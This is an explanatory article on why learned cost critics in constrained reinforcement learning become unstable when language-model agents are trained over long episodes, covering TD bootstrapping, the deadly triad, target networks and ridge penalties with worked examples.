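# Why learned estimates of future harm become unstable when language-model agents are trained over long episodes

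## What is a cost critic, and what does it mean for it to bootstrap?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to train language models as agents, which run commands, edit files or call web services over many rounds instead of writing a single answer. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the policy is the rule the model uses to pick its next output.

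A cost critic is a neural network that predicts, from any point in an episode, how much harm the agent will still do before the end. An agent's output can cause harm many steps later, and these predictions let training penalise the step that created the danger, not just the one right before the damage. Researchers usually bootstrap the critic, which means training it partly on its own predictions from later steps in the episode. Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from unfinished episodes and makes the training signal less noisy. However, it also lets errors in some predictions spread to others, which can't happen when harm is simply averaged over finished episodes.

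### Reward and cost kept apart

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman from 1999. At each step t the agent is in a state, takes an action, and receives two numbers: a reward r for progress on the task and a cost c for harm. The task is to find the policy π that solves

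$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

where J_r is the same kind of expected sum for reward, d is the cost budget, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future amounts for each step of delay. Note that the budget limits an average. A policy can stay within it and still do something terrible now and then; Kushwaha and colleagues treat a limit that must hold at every single step as a different and stricter kind of constraint.

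To solve the problem, most methods put a price μ on cost. They train the policy on reward minus μ times cost, and they adjust the price as they go:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

with α a small step size. The price goes up while the agent overspends its budget and comes down when there is slack. (Papers tend to write this multiplier as λ, the same letter they use for a parameter of advantage estimation that comes up below. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

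Papers differ on whether to discount cost, and the choice has large effects in long episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues discount it. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026), a study of simulated robots, discounts the reward but sets its budget of 25 per episode on the undiscounted sum of costs.

### An example: the cleanup script

Suppose an agent tidies up a user's project folder in an episode of 20 turns. A turn is one model response, including any tool call, plus the environment's reply. The model generates 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, or 6,000 per episode. At turn 3, it writes a wrong path into a cleanup script. This has no immediate effect. At turn 18, 4,500 generated tokens later, it runs the script, which deletes the user's files. That step has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Such a deletion occurs in 1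 episode in 500.

For simplicity, suppose that a wrong path always leads to the deletion and that nothing else does harm. Then the expected cost is 0.002 at the start of an episode. Right after turn 3, it is 1 if the path is wrong and 0 otherwise. A perfect cost critic's estimate would jump from 0.002 to 1 as soon as the agent wrote the wrong path, and stay there through the uneventful turns that follow.

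### The quantities a cost critic learns from

What the critic tries to match is the cost value, the expected cost still to come under the current policy:

$$V_c(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big]$$

where T is the number of steps in the episode. With γ at 1 and at most one unit of harm per episode, this is just the probability that the harm will happen. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the mirror image for single responses: the value of a half-written response is the probability that the finished one will be safe.

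The policy update needs a related quantity, the cost advantage. Write Q_c(s, a) for the expected cost to come if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Then

$$A_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$$

A positive cost advantage means an action leads to more harm than the policy's average from that point, and training makes the action less likely. In the example, writing the wrong path at turn 3 has an advantage of 1 − 0.002 = 0.998. Running the script at turn 18 has an advantage of about 0, since by then the deletion was coming anyway. A good critic is useful because it attributes the harm to the mistake at turn 3.

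Nobody can observe V_c directly, so the critic needs a training target. One candidate is the Monte Carlo return, the total cost actually observed from a point to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k c_{t+k}$$

The other is the one-step temporal-difference (TD) target, which looks one step ahead and then substitutes the critic's own prediction V for everything after that. The gap between this target and the present prediction is the TD error:

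$$y_t = c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \delta_t = y_t - V(s_t)$$

Monte Carlo and TD set different targets for the first episode in which the deletion happens, counting one turn as one step. The Monte Carlo target is 1 at every turn up to and including 18. That is correct from turn 4 on. For turns 1 to 3 it is far too high, and the average comes back to 0.002 only because 499 in every 500 episodes are harmless. The TD target is 1 at turn 18 only. At turn 17 it is 0 plus the critic's prediction for turn 18, which is still close to 0.002. If the critic were a lookup table and training replayed this one episode, updating every entry once per pass from the previous pass's predictions, the increase would move back one turn per pass and take fifteen passes to reach the state that follows the mistake. A neural network generalises between similar states, so it may get there sooner, or may wrongly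 raise its predictions for other histories.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) lets the researcher choose a point between the two. It adds up TD errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

When λ = 0, the advantage estimate uses only the immediate TD error, and when λ = 1, it is based on the observed outcome. The training target is the advantage estimate plus the critic's old prediction, Â_t + V(s_t).

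### The state is a transcript, and a step can be a token or a turn

In a control task, the state might be a few dozen numbers, such as positions, speeds and distances to hazards. In a text episode, it consists of the user's instructions and everything the model has written and the tools have returned so far. Such a state almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar transcripts.

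The history is also incomplete. The wrong path is in the transcript from turn 3 onwards, but the files at risk are on a disk that the model can observe only through tool output. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) accordingly describes a language-model agent's episode as a partially observable process in which actions and observations alternate. If the software around the model trims old turns to save space, the wrong path may disappear from the critic's input. Even a perfect critic could then at best predict the average future cost over all the histories that look the same after trimming.

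That description counts one action and one observation as a step, so the example has 20 steps. Training code for language models more often treats every generated token as an action, which gives the example 6,000 steps. Tokens from tools join the history but don't count as steps, because the policy didn't choose them. In nearly every token-level transition, the next state is just the old one with a token appended, and the environment affects the state only at the end of a turn.

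Whether a step is a turn or a token matters because γ and λ apply once per step. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the TD error at turn 18 enters the advantage at turn 3 with weight 0.95^15, about 0.46, if steps are turns. If steps are tokens, the weight is 0.95^4500, or roughly 10^−100. The deletion then contributes effectively nothing to the advantage of the tokens that spelled out the wrong path, so any signal about the harm has to come from a rise in the critic's predictions between those tokens and the deletion.

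### Where training really bootstraps

Having a critic is not the same thing as bootstrapping. Set λ to 1 and write out the GAE sum. The intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, which leaves

$$\hat A_t = G_t - V(s_t) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T)$$

If the episode has really ended, V(s_T) is 0 by definition. With λ = 1, the critic's target Â_t + V(s_t) is then G_t, which contains no predictions, so a critic trained this way on complete episodes does not bootstrap. The policy update still subtracts the critic's predictions from the return as a baseline, but errors in a baseline add noise without changing the average direction of the update.

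When λ is below 1, the later predictions don't fully cancel, so they remain part of the target. They make up more of the target as λ gets smaller.

Bootstrapping is less obvious when an episode is cut short, either because the agent hits a limit on tokens, turns or time, or because the training system splits long episodes into segments, as some do. Suppose the example stops at turn 15, when nothing has been deleted. The observed cost is 0, so only V(s_T) can make the target reflect the danger. If the training code uses the critic's prediction for V(s_T), it bootstraps, even at λ = 1. If it uses 0, it trains the critic to treat wrong paths as harmless. Zero is right when the limit is a true ending, after which nobody will run the script. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which studies constrained training of several cooperating agents in control tasks, uses a cost discount of 1, gives the cost its own λ,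 and explicitly does not bootstrap past the end of a completed episode.

Other critics learn from stored data. These methods keep a buffer of past steps, each with its state, action, cost and next state, and reuse it long after the policy has changed. Because the costs that followed a stored step came from an older policy, the method replaces them with a current prediction. Simsir and colleagues train their safety critics this way. Fitting the critic to the full returns of stored episodes would avoid bootstrapping, but without some correction the critic would estimate the old policy's cost. Bootstrapping from stored data combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, the so-called deadly triad, under which value estimates can diverge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the common pitfalls the assumption that convergence proofs for lookup tables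 also hold for neural networks.

### Four faults that share one name

People say "unstable" of a critic for at least four reasons, and the reasons call for different treatment.

| Fault | What the estimates do | In the example, where the true value at the start is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited growth | Each update puts a larger prediction into the next target, with no ceiling | The estimate passes 1, the most an episode can cost, and goes on to 10, then 1,000 |
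| Drift | They move away from the true expected cost and stay away | The estimate sits at 0.02 however many episodes come in |
| High variance | They are right on average but scatter from batch to batch | A batch of 500 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no deletion; the next may contain two |
| Lag | They fit an earlier policy | After an update the agent writes the wrong path in 1 episode in 50; the true value is now 0.02 and the estimate is still 0.002 |

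Soft divergence is an intermediate case between growth and drift, in which estimates rise above any possible true value and then stop rising. In the example, an estimate that stopped at 3 would be soft divergence.

Unlimited growth of this kind requires bootstrapping. Variance is usually worst without bootstrapping, and lag can occur with or without it. Drift can come from several sources, including the critic's own predictions. Comparing an estimate with the true value at a single point in training won't always show whether the error is drift or lag. For example, an estimate of 0.002 when the true value is 0.02 could be either. One test is to freeze the policy and keep training the critic on fresh episodes, which eliminates lag but not drift.

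Drift does less damage when it is the same in every state. With γ = 1, a uniform offset cancels out of every TD error except the one at the end of the episode. Uneven drift is harmful because it can shrink the difference that the cost advantage should measure, for example when estimates are too low after a wrong path and about right after a correct one.

### Safe RLHF and the single-response setting

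*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the separate treatment of reward and cost to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to tune a chatbot on people's preferences. Crowdworkers compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness data. During training, they estimated reward and cost advantages separately with GAE, which implies a critic for each, and combined them with an adjustable multiplier.

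On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. Subtracting cost from reward at a fixed weight did not match the adjustable multiplier at any of the seven weights tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

A cost model scores a finished response, while a cost critic predicts that score from a partial one. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that because the cost model learns mostly from pairwise rankings, it can rate a safe response as unsafe merely for being less safe than another, and that it overreacts to keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rates the response unsafe even though it suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. A critic that predicted such scores perfectly would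 be stable but still wrong about harm. Pandit and colleagues also blame the multiplier updates for unstable training, which is a separate problem from the critic's four faults.

Dai and colleagues set the multiplier from a moving average of the cost model's scores, and Simsir and colleagues set theirs from the costs of recently completed episodes. Neither uses the critic for this step. In designs like these, a bad critic assigns blame to the wrong parts of an episode, but the comparison with the budget still uses observed cost. Safe RLHF's cost also measures more than harm, because it includes half of the penalty for straying from the original model at every token. Since a harmless response should also get a negative score, the critic's estimates have no natural floor at zero.

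The setting is also much easier than an agent's. Each episode is a single response, limited to 512 tokens when training the reward and cost models. The cost model gives its score at the last token, and it can score the harm immediately because the harm is in the text. There are no tool replies, and no deletion happens fifteen turns later. Dai and colleagues describe the method as limited to single-turn conversations and leave a multi-turn version to future work.

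Later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the separate advantages to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning and so needs no critic. *SafeDojo* (2026), on models that control robots from images and instructions, also needs no critic because it computes the cost advantage by comparing a group of attempts with one another.

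### What evidence exists

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how a bootstrapped cost critic behaves in a multi-turn language-model agent, although such agents have been trained under constraints. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) treats breaches of dialogue policy as costs and regulates them with a multiplier. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) turns a limit on the chance of overspending into terms of the reward. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) sets budgets for requests, delays and failures, and notes that most constrained methods were developed on short-horizon problems with a single cost. Much of the cost in this work is money, time or rule-breaking, and the papers don't show whether a critic can predict a deletion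 fifteen turns ahead.

The relevant evidence comes from two neighbouring areas. Reward critics in language-model agents also involve long transcripts and unpredictable tools, but task success is usually far more common than 1 episode in 500. Cost critics in control tasks predict the right quantity, but they use compact states and small networks. For instance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses separate four-layer networks for reward and cost, each 256 units wide. Applying findings from either area to cost critics in language-model agents is an inference, and it can fail where the settings differ.

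The nearest thing to a direct test is ReGuard, a safety monitor built on a language model of about one billion parameters and described in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025). It bootstraps in the full sense, training on a buffer of stored steps and computing its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network. In a simulated driving task, it correctly identified 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy went on to keep the car safe, but only 56% of those from which the policy failed, so it badly overestimated its ability to recover.

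ReGuard's results may not carry over to the cleanup script. Its network predicts how close the car will come to failure, not a sum of costs. Each action in the driving task is a single token, and the prompt describes the car's current position without a transcript of earlier steps, so the task lacks the long history. Pandya and colleagues also report no version of ReGuard trained on observed outcomes alone, so we can't tell how much of the error bootstrapping caused. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, trained two safety values on the internal states of language models, one from sampled outcomes and one by bootstrapping. They started the bootstrapped version from the other's trained weights, so it never had to learn from its own untrained predictions.

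## Can the estimates grow without limit in language-model agent training?

In theory, the estimates can grow without limit if training combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Many language-model pipelines lack one of these or have it only in a mild form. In the largest experiment on the question, which trained networks to play Atari games, estimates often became unrealistically high, but none grew without limit. No published run of a language-model agent appears to show unlimited growth in estimates of reward or harm, though few papers report the critic's predictions in enough detail to tell.

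### How a wrong estimate feeds itself

In a simple example with two states, the critic's estimates depend on a single adjustable number w. The critic predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and no step causes harm, so both true values are 0 and w should be 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses this example and credits it to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

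Now train only on the step from the first state to the second. The TD target is 0 + γ·2w, so with step size α the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 1.098, so w grows by 9.8% per update, or about 107-fold in 50 updates. An estimate that starts at 0.002, the true value at the start of the cleanup example, passes 1 at the 67th update and keeps growing. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but the target also depends on w and rises almost twice as much.

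Removing any part of the triad stops this growth. If the two states had separate entries in a lookup table, the first estimate would approach γ times the second and stay there. If the target were the Monte Carlo return, which is 0 here, w would shrink by 10% with each update.

With on-policy data, the second state gets updates too. If that state ends the episode, its target is 0 and its error is −2w. Its estimate moves by 2 for every unit of w, so the update changes w by 0.1 × 2 × (−2w), a cut of 40%. With one such cut for every 9.8% rise, w shrinks overall.

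The correction is weaker if the process can stay in the second state. Suppose it stays with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise ends. The target is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 2w, or 1.782w, which is close to the estimate of 2w, so each update reduces w by only about 4.4%. Updating each state once now increases w by about 5%. To stop the growth, the second state needs more than two updates for each update of the first. On-policy data provide ten on average, because the process spends an average of ten steps there. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the estimates still diverge for large enough γ if both states are updated equally often, but converge if each state is updated as often as the process visits it.

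### What the theory guarantees

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning converges with probability 1 for linear critics, which multiply fixed features of the state by adjustable weights. The proof assumes that the states come from the process's own trajectory and that some technical conditions hold, such as step sizes shrinking at a suitable rate. They state the result for future cost, so it doesn't need to be converted from reward. It also assumes a fixed policy, which is never quite true during training.

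On-policy data matter, roughly, because they make the updates pull the estimates towards one fixed point. Suppose the distance between two sets of estimates is measured by weighting each state by how often the process visits it. Replacing the estimates with their bootstrapped targets shrinks this distance to at most γ times its size. Fitting the critic's weights to those targets picks the closest function the critic can represent, which can't increase the distance. If training samples the states at other frequencies, the fit minimizes a different distance and may stretch distances by more than bootstrapping shrinks them. The shorter conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, reports that for any sampling frequencies other than the process's own, there is some process and some linear critic for which one-step TD diverges. This result establishes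 that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

Convergence also doesn't mean the answer is accurate. The conference version bounds the error at the limit:

$$\|V_\infty - V_c\| \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\|V_{\text{best}} - V_c\|$$

where V_best is the closest a linear critic with these features could get to the true cost value V_c. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 6 for λ = 0.95, and 1 for λ = 1. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, a critic can satisfy every condition of the theorem and come to rest a long way from the truth, which is drift in the sense used here.

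A language model with a frozen backbone and a trained linear value head is a linear critic, so the theorem applies to it. Developers usually train the backbone as well, which makes the critic nonlinear, and the guarantee then no longer holds, even for on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a smooth nonlinear critic that diverges on the process's own trajectory. They called it "a warning rather than a ban" because the critic was contrived and they couldn't say whether ordinary neural networks would also diverge.

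Later theory has proved convergence in some special cases. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) gives two settings in which convergence was known: linear critics in any environment, and any smooth critic in a reversible environment, meaning one whose steps look statistically the same run backwards. Text generation isn't reversible, because a transcript only gets longer. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) proves on-policy convergence for "lazy" training, where the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. A language model's weights may or may not stay that close when it learns a new task. *TD Convergence* (2023) still said that little was known about nonlinear critics. Theory therefore can't yet tell us whether a critic with a trained backbone will diverge.

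### How often it happened in Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues tested the matter on variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier system that learned to play Atari games from the screen. This is evidence about reward critics in control tasks, from small networks with two convolutional layers. DQN satisfies all three conditions: a network estimates the value of each action, the targets contain the network's own estimates, and the data come from a buffer of old steps.

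"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tested 336 configurations on 57 games, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The paper counted any run with an estimate beyond 100 as soft divergence.

The estimates did not overflow in any run. Many exceeded a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later. The two-state example behaves the same way if the critic gets a second adjustable number u, so that its estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These estimates climb at first as if diverging, then return to 0.

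Soft divergence was common, however, and its frequency depended on how much of each ingredient the configuration had.

| Change to the training set-up | Update rule | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| Larger network instead of the smallest | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
| Strong priority for steps with large TD errors, instead of uniform sampling | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
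| The same priority | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |

The effect of network size surprised them. They had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables and diverge less.

Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest estimate among the next actions, soft-diverged in 61% of runs overall. Picking the highest estimate favours estimates that happen to be too high. A variant that reduced this bias but still computed its targets with the network being trained soft-diverged in 33% of runs, and the rules that used a separate target network soft-diverged least often. The critics in most language-model training predict the average outcome under the current policy. They take no maximum over actions, so they lack this source of inflation, and the Atari rates probably overstate the risk for them.

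The finding about sampling priority is more worrying for estimates of harm. When a deletion occurs in only 1 episode in 500, developers may want to show the critic the harmful steps more often than they occur. Doing so changes the sampling frequencies in the way that raised soft divergence in the Atari runs, but it is an inference that a critic estimating harm from text would react similarly.

Runs with soft divergence usually played worse. Some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the actions were ranked about right. Constrained training is likely to be more sensitive to inflated estimates, because it weighs the cost advantage against the reward advantage. If the critic overestimates cost tenfold, harmless but slightly risky actions look ten times worse relative to their benefits, even when their ranking is correct.

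### The three conditions in language-model pipelines

Training always uses function approximation, because no table could hold an estimate for every transcript. With λ = 1 and complete episodes, there is no bootstrapping, so this kind of growth is impossible. But with λ = 0.95 per token, bootstrapped estimates make up almost the whole target at tokens thousands of positions before the harm.

Training data can become off-policy in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains a critic alongside the policy, collects a batch of episodes and splits it into mini-batches for successive updates. After the first update, the remaining episodes come from a slightly older policy. In *ST-PPO*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions with a search tool, using batches of 512 split into mini-batches of 256. In a harsher test they used mini-batches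 of 128, which gives one on-policy update followed by three that are increasingly off-policy. Asynchronous systems widen the gap because some machines keep generating episodes with an old copy of the model while others train the new one. In a long episode, the early turns may come from an older copy than the late ones. Stored episodes can come from even older copies.

But old data alone don't recreate the two-state example. Suppose a critic of V_c trains, with equal weight, on every step of complete episodes from last week's policy. It updates each state as often as that policy visited it, and its targets follow the steps that policy took, so the data are on-policy for last week's policy. A linear critic would converge, but it would estimate V_c for last week's policy instead of today's.

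The estimates can again grow without limit when the states the pipeline updates no longer match the states it bootstraps from. Sampling individual steps by priority causes this mismatch. So does correcting for lag, either by multiplying each TD error by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old one's, or by replacing the stored next action with one the current policy would choose. Both corrections make the critic estimate values for the current policy, but the training data still contains states at the old policy's frequencies.

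Cutting episodes short can make the estimates grow without limit even when the data is fresh. If a limit stops every episode at turn 15 and the code bootstraps there, the prediction at turn 15 is used to compute a target but is never itself trained towards one, just like the prediction for the second state in the example. The estimates then grow only if the network generalises in such a way that an update raises the prediction at turn 15, multiplied by γ, by more than it raises the prediction it was meant to correct. Two transcripts that differ by a single token are nearly identical, so the two increases are probably about equal, but there seems to be no measurement of which is larger in practice.

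Some of the most off-policy methods for language models have no critic. Li and colleagues describe two, ARPO and RePO, that mix stored responses into training. Both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, so they have no learned estimate that could grow without limit. ReGuard, the language-model driving monitor, combines all three conditions, but its reported fault was overconfidence about recovery.

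### A ceiling turns growth into drift

An ordinary value head is a linear layer, so its output has no upper limit. When an episode can contain at most one unit of harm, the designer can pass that output through a sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1 whatever the data. The critic then predicts a probability of harm.

They can still be badly wrong. Put the two-state example through a sigmoid, so that the estimates are σ(w) and σ(2w), and again train only the first state with γ = 0.99. The true probability of harm is 0. The estimate stops moving where

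$$\sigma(w) = 0.99\,\sigma(2w)$$

This equation has two solutions, at estimates of about 0.505 and 0.990. If the first state's estimate starts below 0.505, it falls towards 0, the correct value. If it starts above 0.505, it moves to 0.990 and stays there. The same critic trained on the same data can therefore end up predicting either safety or near-certain harm, depending on its initial estimate. The TD error goes to zero in both cases, so a plot of the training error would look fine either way.

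With γ = 1, which is common for language models, adding the same constant to every prediction leaves the TD errors unchanged until the episode reaches a real end. If a limit cuts every episode short and the code bootstraps at the cut, a constant prediction of 0.3 gives zero TD error on every harmless episode, and so does a constant prediction of 0.9. Only real endings and observed harms determine the right level for the predictions.

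The loss function affects how quickly the critic can correct a wrong estimate. With squared error, the update is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a critic whose predictions are wrongly near 0 or 1 corrects them very slowly, even after better data arrive. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for predicting probabilities, the update doesn't have this factor.

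For costs that can add up to more than 1, the designer can scale the sigmoid or clip the targets to the largest possible total. Both methods require knowing that total. A bound of 25 on a quantity that averages 0.002 also still allows a lot of soft divergence.

### A search agent that collapsed

Li and colleagues report the failure closest to a runaway critic in a multi-turn language-model agent, though their critic estimated reward rather than harm. They used token-level PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The agent could consult a copy of Wikipedia over at most three turns, with inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so these episodes are much shorter than the cleanup example. They examined one failed run in detail, plotting the estimated advantages, the share of valid tool calls, the size of the policy gradient, and the success rate.

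Around steps 250 to 300, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The policy gradient exploded, and the success rate dropped sharply. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues named unreliable critic estimates on off-policy samples as a root cause. A revised version, which calls the method SORL, attributes SORL's stability to smaller updates from batches dominated by "unreliable off-policy samples".

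The failed run is weak evidence about bootstrapping. Li and colleagues report using λ = 1 and γ = 1 in their experiments. If the failed run also used them, its critic learned from observed outcomes, and its errors could not have fed back into its training targets as in the two-state example, unless the code bootstrapped where it cut off long inputs, which they don't discuss. They write that errors in multi-turn training travel backwards through TD updates and compound, but this is a fair description only if λ is below 1.

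The plots also don't show whether the critic failed first. With λ = 1, the advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction, so it varies more if either of them does. A policy that starts writing invalid tool calls also produces transcripts that the critic wasn't trained on. The bad estimates could have caused the collapse or resulted from it, or each could have made the other worse. Li and colleagues split the PPO gradient into parts, one of which is the error in the advantages. They measured a different part, the contribution of tokens that PPO discards because their probabilities have changed too much, and found that it grew exponentially. Measuring the advantage error would require the true value function, which is unknown.

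Two of their other results suggest that the critic isn't the only cause. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed even earlier on the same kind of task, and its metrics stopped being valid numbers around step 160. Their fix for PPO also doesn't change how the critic is trained. It uses one probability ratio per turn instead of one per token, and it shrinks the policy update when the discarded part is large. With these changes, PPO didn't collapse in runs averaged over three trials, including the harsher test with four mini-batches per batch. The critic may still be part of the cause, because a steadier policy also gives it transcripts more like those it has already seen.

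The run shows that a language-model agent can fail abruptly after hundreds of apparently healthy steps, with wild advantages as one of the symptoms. Seeing the same symptoms in a run with a cost critic would not be enough to show that the critic's estimates were diverging. Testing for divergence would require plotting the critic's predictions against the costs that followed, in two runs that differ only in λ.

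## Do target networks keep the estimates stable?

A target network slows the growth of runaway estimates but doesn't always stop it. It is a second copy of the critic, which the code keeps frozen or updates slowly and uses only to compute training targets. A penalty on large weights can stop the growth, but in a cost critic it also pulls every estimate towards "no harm". The target network also delays the critic's response when an agent learns a new harmful behaviour. Target networks matter most for critics that learn from stored episodes, since PPO already holds its targets fixed for a few updates at a time.

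### A frozen copy slows the growth

Write w for the weights of the critic in training and θ for the weights of the copy. The TD target becomes

$$y_t = c_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})$$

and fitting it changes only w. With periodic copying, the code sets θ equal to w after a fixed number of updates. With slow averaging, also called Polyak averaging, it moves the copy a small fraction β of the way after every update:

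$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(w - \theta)$$

A common choice for β is 0.005.

In the earlier two-state example, the critic predicts w and 2w and trains only on the first state. With a frozen copy whose weight is θ, the target is 2γθ, which doesn't change as w is trained, so w settles at 1.98θ for γ = 0.99. The code then copies w into θ, and w grows by another factor of 1.98 during the next freeze. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that updating the copy periodically only slows the divergence in this example.

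A target network can greatly slow the growth of an estimate. In the Atari runs, the code replaced the target network's copy every 2,500 game steps and trained once every four steps, so each copy stayed fixed for 625 updates. With that schedule and a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 0.002 passes 1 after about 5,600 updates, compared with 67 without a copy. If the copy is updated by slow averaging with β = 0.005, the estimate grows by about 0.45% per update, compared with 9.8% without a copy, and passes 1 after about 1,250 updates.

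The frozen copy also seems to help in practice. The Atari runs trained reward critics in control tasks, and some used update rules that already reduced overestimation. Among those runs, taking the target values from the frozen copy cut the share with soft divergence from 33% to about 10%.

A target network doesn't prevent drift, because it doesn't change the values at which the estimates can settle. Once w and θ are equal, the target is the same as it would be without a target network. The sigmoid critic from the previous section would therefore still settle at 0.990 if it started too high. ReGuard, the driving monitor, used a target network and was still overconfident.

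### A penalty can stop it, but it favours "no harm"

A ridge penalty adds a cost for large weights to the critic's loss. In the two-state example, the critic then minimises (2γθ − w)² + ηw², where η sets the strength of the penalty, and each freeze ends at

$$w = \frac{2\gamma}{1+\eta}\,\theta$$

The estimates shrink from one freeze of the target network to the next only if 2γ/(1 + η) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, this requires η above 0.98.

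Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved a general version of this result for linear critics. Their argument has three steps:

1. The copy changes much more slowly than the critic, so at any moment the critic is solving an ordinary regression problem with nearly fixed targets.
2. The ridge penalty makes the solution of that regression move by less than the copy moves.
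3. The copy follows the solution, so both approach a single resting point.

The proof also needs two projections, which pull the weights back if they get too large. The projections rarely take effect in practice, but they keep the copy changing slowly enough for the first step to hold.

The result covers data from any policy that keeps returning to every state and action, however different it is from the current policy. It also requires the critic's features to be non-redundant and small relative to the penalty. Developers can always scale the features down enough, but this has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. A value head on a frozen backbone could satisfy these assumptions with γ below 1, but a critic with a trained backbone doesn't. Zhang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

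Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Baird's example, a small artificial problem Leemon Baird designed in 1995 to make TD learning diverge. The estimates converged with a target network even when there was no penalty (η = 0), but diverged without one even when there was a mild penalty. A target network alone is therefore sometimes enough, though the two-state example shows that it isn't always. Zhang and colleagues leave open how small η can be in general.

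The penalty is a problem for a cost critic because it pulls estimates towards zero. Suppose a critic has a separate weight for each state, and the agent has just written the wrong path, which makes a deletion certain and the true expected cost 1. If training used only that state, a penalty of 0.98 would lower the estimate to 0.505, as if the deletion had only about a 50% chance of happening.

Rare states suffer much more. If a state makes up a fraction p of the training data and its target is y, the penalised estimate is

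$$V = \frac{p}{p+\eta}\,y$$

In the cleanup example, the state just after the mistake occurs once in 500 episodes of 20 turns, or once in 10,000 turns. Even with η at 0.01, the estimate for that state would be about 1% of its target. Bootstrapping then repeats the shrinkage at every turn between the deletion and the mistake. The effect should be milder in a neural network, which shares weights between states, but rare harm still has the least data to counteract the penalty.

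The guarantee is also weaker for rare states. One term in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the final error is proportional to η and to the frequency of the rarest state-action pair raised to the power −2.5. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the frequency factor is 10 billion. The bound is a worst case, but at that size it doesn't usefully limit the error in an estimated probability.

A small penalty can also improve accuracy. In another two-state problem, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the data came from one state. Without a penalty, the error at the resting point became arbitrarily large when that share was near 71%. A penalty of 0.02 removed this spike, but 0.01 was too small to do so. For a cost critic, the safest choice is probably the smallest penalty that prevents runaway growth in the estimates, with both high and low predictions checked against the harms that followed.

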